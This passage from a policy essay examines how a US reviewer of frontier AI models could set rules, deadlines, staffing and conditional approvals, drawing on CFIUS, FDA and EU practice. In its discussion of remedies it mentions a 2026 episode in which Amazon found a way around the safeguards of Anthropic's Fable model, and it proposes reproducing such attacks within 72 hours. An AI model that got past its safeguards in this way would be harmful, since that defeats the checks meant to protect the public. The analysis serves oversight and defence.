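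GAO then asked whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting it. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because the decision not to enforce applied to every company, had future effect and suspended the licence requirements in practice. It concluded that Commerce should have submitted the decision. GAO did not treat the planned rescission as a rule, because Commerce had not yet completed it.

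GAO made its finding a year after the press release and has no power to cancel a policy. Still, its reasoning could apply to other informal documents. GAO had earlier classified some Federal Reserve letters to banks as rules because they set expectations that shaped how banks operated. The unpublished framework of August 2026 may shape how AI developers operate in the same way.

The Diffusion Rule reflects poorly on interim rulemaking, though prior comment might not have saved it, because a new administration can stop enforcing a rule however carefully its predecessor made it. Prior comment would have provided a public record of objections and answers for judging the charge that the rule was ill-conceived. The press release also left companies with contradictory instructions, since the Code required a licence to export certain weights and the department responsible for the Code said to ignore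 that requirement. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on other provisions.

### Who comments and who changes the rule

Notice and comment would be a good defence against capture if many kinds of people took part and officials weighed their arguments evenly, but the evidence that either happens is weak. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied about 1,700 comments on 40 rules from four federal agencies. Businesses and their associations sent more than half of the comments, and public interest groups sent about 6 percent. The agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business wanted, and more so when business supplied a larger share of the comments.

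Much of the influence on a rule comes before the public can comment on it. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before a rule was proposed, industry had on average about 170 times as many recorded informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules.

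Neither study meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Companies often know more about their own plants than officials do, and a change they ask for may improve the rule. But the studies undermine the claim that an open comment period is enough to prevent capture. Frontier AI is probably a harder case than air pollution, because the developers hold most of the evidence and employ many of the people who can interpret it.

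Public comments make influence easier to see. If a rule changes after one laboratory asks for the change, a rival, a journalist or a judge can compare the request with the official explanation. Private consultation on a draft leaves no public record to compare. The reviewer should therefore log its contacts with developers from the day it starts work on a rule, and publish the log with the proposal. It could also pay university groups to test the evidence and submit comments, because an invitation to comment is of little use to people who cannot afford the computing power to check a benchmark.

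### Mass and machine-written comments

When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed, and one college student had submitted more than 7 million against the repeal.

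Those comments mostly repeated a few texts, which made them fairly easy to group. Max Weiss (2019), then a student, showed in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* that fake comments would not stay this easy to group. Weiss used a language model to send 1,001 distinct comments on an Idaho health care proposal, more than half of all comments received, and withdrew them afterwards. People asked to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

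In principle, the number of comments should not matter, because comments are not votes and an agency can treat a million copies of one argument as one argument. The newer danger is that anyone who wants to delay a rule can now produce many different, plausible technical objections for very little money. Officials have to answer each significant objection, and a court may overturn the rule if they miss a sound one.

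Agencies will need AI to sort public comments, which creates a conflict of interest when the rule concerns the company that makes the sorting model. The reviewing agency could run models from at least two developers, have staff read a random sample of what the models discarded, and publish its list of the distinct arguments for a few days so that commenters can point out omissions. It could also ask commenters to disclose who paid for their work. Banning machine-written comments would be nearly impossible to enforce, and it would be a mistake because it would exclude sound technical points from groups such as small charities that use a model to draft them.

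### Two quicker forms of consultation

The European Union put the detailed guidance for its general-purpose AI rules in a code of practice. Drafting opened on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published three drafts, in November, December and March, taking comments on each. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they are complying with the law.

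Nine months is quick for a document of that scope, and participants could see how the text had changed between rounds. Unlike an American agency, the chairs did not have to answer each significant objection. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which campaign groups such as Corporate Europe Observatory criticized as privileged access. The EU process was faster than American rulemaking but had a similar weakness.

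California has instead set a fixed date, with a yearly review of the definitions in SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, but the law does not require a published draft or a comment period. The yearly review may not improve the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty behind such laws as an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. A known date for revision eases the dilemma, because officials can adopt an imperfect figure knowing when they will reconsider it.

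A reviewer could combine the two, using California's regular date and the EU's published drafts, and add the American duty to answer.

### A division of labour

The parts of a review change at different speeds, so they should not all go through the same procedure.

| What officials are deciding | Procedure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must submit a model, permitted grounds for restriction, deadlines, rights of appeal | Full notice and comment, with the technical basis published | Once, then a review every few years |
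| Compute or spending figures, pass marks, approved test methods | Scheduled update with a 21-day comment period and written answers | Every six months |
| Test questions and classified test networks | No public comment; outside experts with security clearance audit them | Whenever officials replace them |

For an update in the middle row, the reviewer might publish its proposal and data on day 0, close comments on day 21, issue the new figures on day 45 and put them into force on day 75. That is still longer than the gap between Anthropic's two Mythos models, but it is two and a half months instead of a year or more, and developers would know the dates in advance. Congress should write the timetable into the statute, because a court might otherwise find a 21-day comment period too short for a technical subject.

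The secret part of a rule should be as small as possible. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, recommended limiting the military and foreign affairs exception to matters that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret. A hidden flaw in a test network would meet that standard, but the pass mark and the reason for choosing it usually would not. Section 553 already supports a narrow exception, since it exempts a rule only "to the extent that" a military or foreign affairs function is involved.

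A new reviewer cannot wait for the full procedure before it examines its first model, so it could begin with an interim final rule that expires after 12 months unless officials have answered the comments and replaced it. Expiry would prevent the outcome GAO found in more than half of its cases, but it would leave a gap in the rules if officials missed the deadline.

The line between criteria and figures is the weakest point in this scheme. Raising the limit from three successful attacks in ten to nine in ten would make the criterion meaningless, yet it looks like a technical update. The full rule should therefore set a range, perhaps two to five in ten, and require the full procedure for any limit outside it. Officials will sometimes find the range too narrow when a new kind of model appears. They could then use the good-cause exception, but would have to explain the emergency.

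Developers may object that twice-yearly changes make it impossible to plan a training run that lasts for months. The reviewer could partly address this by judging a model under the figures in force when the developer gave notice of it, unless new evidence showed a serious danger. Safety advocates may object to that concession. They may also object that short comment periods favour companies that already employ lawyers and engineers, and they are probably right about that. Paying independent groups to test each proposal would reduce the companies' advantage but not remove it.

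## Setting deadlines for routine and emergency review

Even with good rules, a reviewer can do harm by delaying a decision. An official who spends three weeks on one company's model and five months on its rival's has favoured the first company, even if both models pass. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that agencies shape policy by choosing when to decide, regardless of what they decide. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected.

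A deadline removes some of this freedom. Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time plus a penalty for missing it. The penalty needs as much thought as the number of days, because cutting a slow agency's budget, for example, may make it slower.

### What happens when time runs out

If a developer may release its model when the reviewer misses a deadline, an understaffed reviewer will let models through without examining them, and the developer gains by answering questions slowly. If the model must instead stay off the market, an official can block it by doing nothing, for example to settle a score. The developer then has no finding to dispute and perhaps no decision to appeal.

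The law can instead let officials extend the deadline if they explain in writing what they still have to do and how long it will take. This works only if they can extend it once, because repeated extensions could let a review go on indefinitely.

For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the best rule is probably to allow release after a single short extension, even if officials haven't decided, because a government with an emergency power can still restrict the model later. Nobody can recall open weights, so an open model should stay unreleased until officials decide, and its developer needs a quick way to ask a court to make them decide.

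The law must also specify when the review period starts, or officials can delay a case by calling the file incomplete. It should pause the period only while officials are waiting for the developer to answer a written question.

### Existing timetables

CFIUS accepts two kinds of filing, a short declaration and a full notice. The table compares its timetable with those for drug approval and the 2026 executive order.

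| Review | Time limit | If the case is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS, short declaration | 30 days | The committee can ask for a full notice or open its own review |
| CFIUS, full notice | 45-day review, then an investigation of up to 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | The committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide |
| FDA, most new drugs | Target of 10 months | The drug stays off the market |
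| FDA, priority drugs | Target of 6 months | The drug stays off the market |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of government access | The developer may go ahead |

The longest route through CFIUS takes 120 days under its formal deadlines. In CFIUS's annual report for 2025, the median case that closed in the first stage took the full 45 days, and the median declaration took the full 30. Officials evidently treat the limit as the normal length of a review, since simple and complicated deals are unlikely to need exactly the same time. The committee is quicker before the review period starts. It generally has 10 business days to accept a formal notice or comment on it, and in 2025 it accepted notices in between three and four business days on average.

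Many deals take longer than 120 days because the parties withdraw their notice and file a new one, which restarts the clock. In 2025 they withdrew 61 of 207 notices and refiled 51 of those. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) puts the refiled share at 25 percent of notices, up from 20 percent in 2024 and 18 percent in 2023. Formally, the parties ask to withdraw and the committee agrees. In most cases the committee had just told them that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. Only eight notices received the official 15-day extension. Congress had made that extension hard to get, so applicants and officials used refiling, which was less restricted, to gain time.

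If officials tell a developer shortly before the deadline that they are not satisfied with a model, the developer is likely to withdraw it under pressure and resubmit it, which would start a new review period. A statute could prevent this by treating a resubmission of substantially the same model as a continuation of the first review. The reviewer should also report the total time since the first submission.

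CFIUS's official averages leave out another kind of delay, the pause in its deadlines when government funding lapses. For cases filed in 2025, those lapses totaled more than 120 days. The autumn 2025 shutdown alone was longer than a 30-day model review would be. Congress could prevent such delays in model review by funding the reviewer through shutdowns.

The 30-day period in the 2026 order replaced the 90 days in a draft that President Trump declined to sign in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Ninety days is as long as a CFIUS review and investigation combined. The shorter period delays developers less, but it limits only the government's access, so a developer can release its model even if the testers have not finished. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that officials may ask for more time anyway.

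### Drug approvals made in a hurry

Congress first imposed review deadlines on the FDA in 1992, in a law that also made drug companies pay fees to fund more staff. Those fees carry their own risk of capture. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, though no law requires the agency to meet its targets.

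However, FDA drug approvals began to pile up just before the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in that period were more likely to need severe safety warnings or leave the market later. Their evidence from the agency's advisory committees suggests that officials cut short the final stage of review, when they settle a drug's label and decide how to manage its known risks. Incentives help explain this, because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear.

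The size of the effect is uncertain. The FDA found mistakes in an earlier study that Carpenter published in 2008. He corrected them but kept his conclusion, and replied that the agency's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the revised figures, which Fierce Healthcare also reported, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later showed severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few would change the ratio substantially.

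Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even without formal quotas or incentives. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths. This is some evidence against the explanation that difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more trouble afterwards, with or without a deadline, because the date does not affect how hard a drug is to assess. The finding also means that abolishing formal deadlines would not stop officials from rushing.

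In a brief for the Cato Institute, the same economists suggest spreading approvals more evenly or sending some from busy periods to a "holding tank" for another look before the final decision. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his co-authors preferred to rely more on staff and less on deadlines, which they expected to give "the same degree of review efficiency" without the added risk.

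An agency reviewing AI models could use a small version of the holding tank, in which a second team would spend two days checking any decision made in the last three days of a review. The timetable would include those two days. The second team should check refusals as well as approvals, because tired testers can wrongly reject a model or wrongly approve one.

### Thirty days, or 72 hours

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes separate timetables for routine and emergency review. He published it about three weeks after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic. A new agency built around CAISI would have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside validation and written findings. Rasser expects the review to add little time because most of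 it would run alongside the developer's own testing.

For a credible and acute threat, the agency would conduct an emergency check within 72 hours. It could then issue a temporary order, have independent experts validate the finding, and publish or deliver a written determination within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse. This default is sensible in an emergency because the government bears the consequences of its own delay.

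Rasser's timetable would not necessarily make a suspension shorter. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, which is within the timetable's 30 days. But officials would have had to check Amazon's claim before acting and justify the restriction in writing afterwards. They could also have chosen a milder remedy, such as a repair and closer monitoring.

Rasser describes the 72-hour emergency check as only "claim triage", in which the agency would test one specific allegation against results it already held from the routine review. This is his reply to the objection that nobody can evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours when developers spend months testing their own. He also points out that CAISI has already carried out more than 40 evaluations.

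This reply is convincing for a case like Fable's. On the first day, testers could try Amazon's method themselves. On the second, they could see whether it worked for more dangerous requests. On the third, they could ask weaker models for the same help, to test Anthropic's claim that the method gave attackers nothing new. The earlier evaluation should already have shown what Fable could do without its safeguards. By Rasser's account, the government's letter followed about 24 hours after the affair began, so a three-day check would have slowed officials down.

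The reply is weaker when the agency has no relevant results, whether because it never tested for the ability in question, the model comes from a company outside the scheme, or the developer has changed the model since the last test. Some allegations also have little to do with the model itself. Laboratory tests could not have shown whether one of Anthropic's partners was too closely linked to China. Failing to reproduce an attack in three days is weaker evidence than reproducing it, so after a failure the agency should report the claim as unconfirmed instead of false.

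Rasser does not say what happens to the model during the 72 hours. Presumably it stays on sale, since the temporary order comes after the check. Seventy-two hours is a long time if attackers are already using the flaw against hospitals. A statute could let officials immediately block the kind of request that exploits the flaw, for no more than 72 hours, while they investigate.

### The people needed to meet a deadline

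Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer receives 40 models a year, spends 30 days on each and assigns six people to each review. The average number of reviews under way is

40 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3.

At six people each, that requires about 20 staff. But if eight developers submit models in the same month, the reviewer needs 48.

With 20 people, the reviewer could form only three full teams. They would finish three of the eight models on day 30, three more on day 60 and the last two on day 90. The developers of those two would face the 90-day wait that the White House had removed from the draft order. The reviewer could meet the deadline for all eight by putting two or three people on each model, but each model would then get less than half the planned work.

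Hiring for the average would cause trouble even without such a rush. If developers submitted models at random times, independently of one another, the number of reviews under way would follow the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events. It gives these results for the same 40 models a year:

| Full teams | Staff | Days on which reviews outnumber teams |
|---|---|---|
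| 3 | 18 | 42% |
| 4 | 24 | 24% |
| 5 | 30 | 12% |
| 6 | 36 | 5% |
| 8 | 48 | Under 1% |

The real shares would probably be higher, because companies time their launches in response to one another. Anthropic released Fable 5 17 days before OpenAI announced its preview of GPT-5.6. But six people per model is a guess, and more automated testing might reduce the number needed.

CAISI has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser, and not all of them can be testers. In the example, they would carry out about as many evaluations in one year as CAISI had completed by July 2026. The office receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Rasser puts the fraction at about one-tenth. He also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost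 about $84 million a year.

Few people defend the present budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). CAISI's leadership has since become less stable. A new director lost the job within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the office still had no permanent head by early November. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the office. The move would remove about a tenth of CAISI's staff, whatever its effect on the office's independence.

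Rasser suggests borrowing specialists from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories, which would let a reviewer cope with a busy month without employing 48 people all year. The specialists would have to train with the permanent staff during quiet periods, because they could hardly learn the tests during a 30-day review. The reviewer should also keep one team free for emergencies, so that 72-hour checks don't delay routine reviews by taking their staff.

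### Testing early, and testing small changes

Officials can do some of the work before the 30 days begin. Mark and Scher note that drug companies deal with the FDA at several stages of development, and they expect that a similar process for AI would mean fewer dangers appear only after approval. A developer could notify the reviewer when it starts training a large model and provide an unfinished version for testing some weeks before completion. The reviewer could then spend most of the 30 days on the finished model and its safeguards. The notice would also help it plan staffing, and the tests would produce some of the stored results that an emergency check depends on.

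Results from early testing go out of date, because a model can gain a lot of ability in the last stages of training and developers often add safeguards near the end. A worrying result from an unfinished version is still a useful warning, but a reassuring one should not count towards approval. Early testing also exposes a company's unfinished work to more people for longer. An office of 30 should probably reserve early testing for the largest training runs.

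Small updates need a faster procedure, because companies change their released models often. The short-form declaration used by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a useful comparison, though it is not especially quick. In 2025 the committee cleared 92 of 140 declarations, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, and said it could not reach a conclusion in 11 others. About a third of applicants therefore spent 30 days on the short route without getting clearance.

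A short check of a model update should take perhaps five days, enough to repeat the main tests and decide whether a full review is needed. Testers should compare the update with the last version that had a full review, so that small changes cannot add up unchecked. An update that only strengthens safeguards shouldn't have to wait for a check. A company that finds a hole in its filters should close it the same day and tell the reviewer afterwards.

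### Rivals in the same queue

When two laboratories submit similar models a week apart, the one that gets its answer first can win customers from the other. The simplest fair rule is to start reviews in the order complete files arrive and give every model the same number of days. Requiring a complete file prevents a company from reserving a place in the queue for a model it hasn't finished. If the reviewer runs short of staff, it should extend the deadline equally for everyone in the queue. It should give written reasons for moving any model ahead of another.

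Faster review is harder to make fair. In 2025 the Treasury began a pilot in which CFIUS collects information from investors before they propose a deal, so that it can handle investment from allies and partners more quickly. Investors from different countries already use the available routes differently. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, Japanese investors filed 18 declarations and 23 notices in 2025, while Chinese investors filed five declarations and 33 notices, many of which were apparently refilings. A foreign investment reviewer has a reason to treat these investors differently, because the buyer's nationality affects the risk.

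Faster review for familiar AI companies would be harder to justify and would mostly help established laboratories. A newcomer's first model would wait longest, so the reviewer would be protecting its regular applicants from competition. Officials can still save time by reusing test results from an earlier version of the same model, but they should offer this to every developer, regardless of reputation.

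The reviewer could also hold back the first model until the second was ready, but that would punish the company that finished first. It would do better to publish the dates after each release, including when the complete file arrived, when and why the review clock stopped, and when officials decided. A developer that suspected favouritism could then compare its wait with its rival's.

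## Approving a model with conditions, as foreign investment review does

Officials reviewing a model will often find a fault that the developer could repair. Refusing the model would then harm the company and its customers more than the fault justifies, while approving it unchanged would leave the danger in place. When a foreign takeover poses a risk that can be reduced, CFIUS uses a mitigation agreement, which lets the deal go ahead if the companies take binding steps to reduce that risk. The American government had no equivalent for models in June 2026, and it published no terms for the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made.

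### How CFIUS arrives at its terms

Section 4565 of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows CFIUS to set terms only against a national security risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". If the American company was already a security risk before the sale, that alone does not justify a condition. CFIUS must also analyse the risk before it negotiates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-based analysis* (2020) requires "credible evidence demonstrating the risk" and an assessment of:

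- the threat, meaning the foreign buyer's intent and ability to harm national security;
- the vulnerabilities, meaning how far the nature of the American business exposes the country to such harm;
- the consequences, meaning what could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited those vulnerabilities.

A hostile government that buys a chain of bakeries is a threat, but the bakeries offer it little to exploit. A friendly pension fund that buys a maker of missile parts poses little threat, even though the company has much that a hostile owner could exploit. Assessing the buyer separately from the business makes officials identify where the danger lies, which also helps them choose a remedy.

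The Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, chooses one or more agencies to negotiate terms. Under a November 2024 rule, CFIUS can give companies as little as three business days to respond to its proposed terms, according to Venable's *A Stronger CFIUS* (2024). It may also impose terms without the companies' agreement. Either way, the statute requires CFIUS to determine that the terms resolve the security concern, and to consider whether they are likely to work, whether compliance can be verified, and whether officials can monitor and enforce them.

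GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) examined 19 agreements. The sample was too small to represent all such agreements, but it shows what companies agree to. The last column lists possible equivalents for an AI model.

| Type of term | Agreements, out of 19 | Example from GAO | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff | 17 | A security officer whom the agencies must approve | A named employee with authority to cut off access |
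| Government inspection | 16 | Access to premises, records and staff | Access to security logs and to the version on sale |
| Written policies | 11 | Limits on what the company may tell its foreign owner | A procedure for checking customers' identity |
| Outside auditor or monitor | 8 | Checks that the company has replaced certain software | A laboratory that retests the safeguards |

The company hires and pays the outside monitor, though the agencies can reject its choice. The statute requires CFIUS to ensure that the monitor has no fiduciary duty to the companies, meaning no legal duty to put their interests first. That removes one conflict of interest, but a monitor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

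Companies that accept the terms get what CFIUS calls a "safe harbor", which means that CFIUS and the president will not review the deal again unless, for example, the companies misstated something important or seriously broke the agreement. Lutnick offered Anthropic much less security when he reserved the right to change the list of trusted partners at any time.

This analysis would have improved the June directive. In his letter, Lutnick named foreign military intelligence as a threat, and Amazon's method of bypassing Fable's safeguards was a possible vulnerability. But Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models offered the same help, was about the consequences. A reviewer following the CFIUS method would have had to address that argument before setting any terms.

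### The enforcement record

CFIUS attaches conditions to a small minority of deals. The figures below come from Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, the Treasury's list of penalties and CFIUS's own reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Notices with conditions of any kind | 25 | 25 |
| Deals cleared after a mitigation agreement | 16 | 15 |
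| Agreements and conditions in force at the end of the year | 242 | 234 |
| Agreements and conditions ended | 25 | 23 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Published penalties | 4 | 0 |

For most of its history CFIUS hardly ever punished a breach. It imposed two penalties before 2023, three in 2023 and four in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement*. By far the largest was the $60 million penalty against T-Mobile. The company had signed an agreement in 2018 over its merger with Sprint, because the merged company would have a foreign owner. Between August 2020 and June 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data, and it was slow to report some of the incidents. CFIUS concluded that the breaches had harmed national security.

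The T-Mobile penalty came in 2024, about three years after the last of those breaches, and a frontier developer might replace its main model several times in that period. A late fine can still deter other companies, but a model reviewer also needs a remedy that works within days, such as the power to restrict the affected feature until the developer complies.

Another company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all the independent directors. That left the security director's post vacant, and the board's security committee stopped functioning. A reviewer that relies on a laboratory's safety officer should therefore specify what happens if that post falls vacant.

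Under the Treasury's guidelines, the response to a breach depends on, among other things, the harm done, whether the company acted deliberately, how long the breach lasted, and whether the company reported and repaired it. A first, accidental breach that did little harm may lead only to a letter recording it. Similar leniency would suit AI, since a reviewer wants a developer to report a failing filter the same day, without waiting for legal advice. For more serious breaches, CFIUS can require a company to submit its future covered deals for up to five years. A reviewer of models could similarly require a developer that broke its conditions to submit every new model, including those below the usual threshold.

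GAO found weaknesses in how the agencies monitored agreements. The number in force had grown from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022, roughly quadrupling between 2012 and 2022. The law requires a plan for monitoring each agreement, but the Department of Homeland Security wrote no specific plans, and Justice Department officials believed that the Treasury kept the plans. CFIUS says that every agreement that took effect in 2025 and is still active has a monitoring plan.

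CFIUS also had no written procedure for deciding when to punish a breach. Its members have to reach consensus on a penalty, and officials told GAO that the lack of a procedure had delayed some cases. GAO reported that by April 2025 the Treasury had drafted one, but the members had not yet agreed to it.

Site visits fell by half in 2025, probably in part because CFIUS lost staff time when government funding lapsed that year. MLex (2026) questioned whether companies would keep complying if inspections declined. The published figures are not enough to tell, because fewer inspections also mean fewer chances to discover a breach.

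### Open-ended, uneven and hard to refuse

Officials told GAO that mitigation agreements generally have no end date. The statute requires the Treasury and the lead agency to review them periodically and end those no longer necessary. But agency staff did not know what evidence would justify ending an agreement, and requests to end one usually took many months. In response to GAO, CFIUS agreed to consider each agreement for termination every two years, an interval that is reasonable for a factory but far too long for a frontier model.

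The workload also grows if conditions do not expire. A reviewer that attached conditions to ten models a year would have 50 sets to monitor after five years if none expired, but about five at a time if each set lasted six months.

The America First Investment Policy (White House, February 2025) says the government will stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, and that agreements in general should consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". The policy has had little visible effect on existing agreements, since CFIUS ended slightly fewer in 2025 than the year before. Dechert reports that the share of notices cleared with mitigation had already fallen from about 15 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024.

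A second complaint is that terms vary from deal to deal and outsiders cannot tell why. CFIUS had never publicly explained how it applied threat, vulnerability and consequence until it published a risk matrix in July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Treasury Launches Consolidated CFIUS Website With Slate of New Features* (2026). The matrix covers eight common kinds of risk, such as technology transfer and cybersecurity, and lists sample terms. Tuesley, Skerry and colleagues (2026), in *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance*, expect the list to help buyers and sellers agree in advance on what is typical. But CFIUS keeps "sole discretion" to propose materially different terms, or to recommend prohibiting a deal without proposing any.

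The companies also bargain from a weak position. If they reject the terms, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who can prohibit it. Courts cannot review that decision, except to enforce the procedural rights recognised in the Ralls case. In 2025 companies abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no adequate terms or because they rejected the terms it offered. Outsiders don't know how many other companies accepted terms they thought unjustified.

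An AI developer would be in an even weaker position than merging companies. Two companies whose merger fails normally keep their existing businesses, but a delayed frontier model loses value every week, and its developer will need the same officials' approval again within months. A statute could help by letting the developer accept a condition and release the model while challenging the condition in court. It should also require officials to put every request in writing, including those they later drop.

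### A golden share in a steel company

The clearest test of whether conditions stay tied to security was the purchase of US Steel by Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, in 2025. President Biden had prohibited it, but President Trump ordered a new review and allowed it in June, provided that the companies signed a national security agreement. They promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028 and gave the government a "golden share" that carries vetoes over company decisions. CFIUS's annual report records one agreement that fits this history, though it does not name the companies.

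The government can veto moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, sending production or jobs abroad, and closing certain plants. These powers have no expiry date, and belong to President Trump by name while he is in office and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. According to The Wall Street Journal, Lutnick told the chief executive that the government would use the golden share to prevent this. The company dropped the plan.

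Some of these terms have a plausible link to security. The statute lists the domestic production needed for national defence among the factors that CFIUS may consider, and a foreign owner might prefer to supply American customers from mills in its own country. But US Steel had already been cutting back at Granite City under American ownership, so that risk does not seem to have come from the sale. CFIUS could have protected military supply by requiring the company to keep supplying the government for a fixed period, which is one of its ordinary terms. The company's name and the location of its headquarters have even less to do with any threat from Japan.

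The investment promise has a deadline, but the golden share has no end date, although the White House had called for limited, concrete obligations only four months earlier. The companies agreed to these terms to escape a prohibition. An AI developer facing a prohibition might likewise agree to build a data centre in a politically important state or give the government a say in its choice of customers.

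### Why not simply ban flexible terms?

The main defence of flexible terms is that they save deals. Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025) points out that even onerous conditions can allow CFIUS to clear a deal it might otherwise have to block. Latham & Watkins' *White House Issues America First Investment Policy* (2025) warns that replacing open-ended agreements with short, finite tasks could lead to more prohibitions. CFIUS attached conditions to 25 notices in each of 2024 and 2025. That shows little sign of such a shift so far, though one year is not much evidence.

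Treasury officials also told GAO that they tailor each agreement to its deal. Some dangers last as long as their cause does. A foreign owner does not lose interest in an American company's data after 12 months, and a model that can help design a weapon can do so for as long as it is available.

This argument supports permanent safeguards, but public rules can impose them instead of private agreements. If every model with a certain ability needs strong filters, the reviewer should require them in public rules that apply to all developers. A condition on an individual model can then address the particular fault that testers found, and end when the developer has repaired it. The reviewer can still tailor each condition, preferably by choosing from standard clauses. Treasury officials told GAO that they had begun to write standard wording for common terms, such as the appointment of a security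 officer.

### Graded remedies for models

Rasser proposes four levels of remedy, so that officials have options that fall between approving a model and withdrawing it. The table's last column gives an example of what each level might require.

| What testers find | Rasser's remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A patch and monitoring | The developer blocks the method and watches for variants |
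| A moderate increase in what people can do with bad intent | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging | Only customers with a verified identity can use the risky features, and the developer records their use |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs | Approved partners use the model until the repairs pass a test |
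| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review and referral to other departments | The developer suspends the dangerous feature, or the whole model if it cannot separate the two |

The government in effect improvised the third level in June 2026, when only selected partners could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. It had started at the fourth level with Anthropic.

The scheme's main weakness is that Rasser does not define "narrow", "moderate" or "high-risk", and Fable shows how much depends on those terms. By Anthropic's account, Amazon had found a narrow weakness that called for a patch. An official who thought the method gave attackers serious new help could have placed the same evidence at the third level. The reviewer should therefore use added risk to decide between levels. It should choose the mildest remedy that would deal with the danger and explain in writing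 why a milder one would fail.

Graded remedies could also tempt officials to intervene more often. An official who would hesitate to withdraw a model may see no harm in adding a small condition to every release. As a rough comparison, CFIUS imposed no conditions on about 88 percent of its 2025 notices. Models may justify conditions more often than takeovers do, but if nearly every model receives one, the reviewer should probably change the general rules instead.

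### Where a model differs from a takeover

A takeover happens once, so CFIUS can review it and then promise not to reopen the case. AI developers change their models constantly, and outsiders find new ways to attack even unchanged models, so a filter that works at approval may fail a month later. Conditions should therefore apply to later versions of a model as well as the one reviewed, or a developer could escape them with an update. The developer still deserves some finality, so the reviewer should reopen an approval only for a breach, a false statement, a significant new ability or a new method of attack, and never because an official has reconsidered the same evidence.

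CFIUS also usually knows which buyer might pose a threat, and can investigate that buyer's owners, past conduct and ties to a foreign government. The threat from a model may come from any of millions of users, or from the model itself if it acts without instructions. Analysts can still ask who might misuse a model and what those people can already do, but they will have less evidence of intent. They will also depend more on monitoring users, and logs of everyone's questions would expose confidential work and private lives, a problem CFIUS rarely faces. A logging condition should therefore cover only the risky kind of request and require the developer to delete the records after a set time.

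The most serious difference between foreign investment review and model review arises when a developer publishes a model's weights. The president can order a foreign owner to sell a company years after the purchase, but nobody can recall published weights. Identity checks, logs and partner lists do nothing once anyone can run the model privately, so the developer of an open model has to satisfy every condition before publication.

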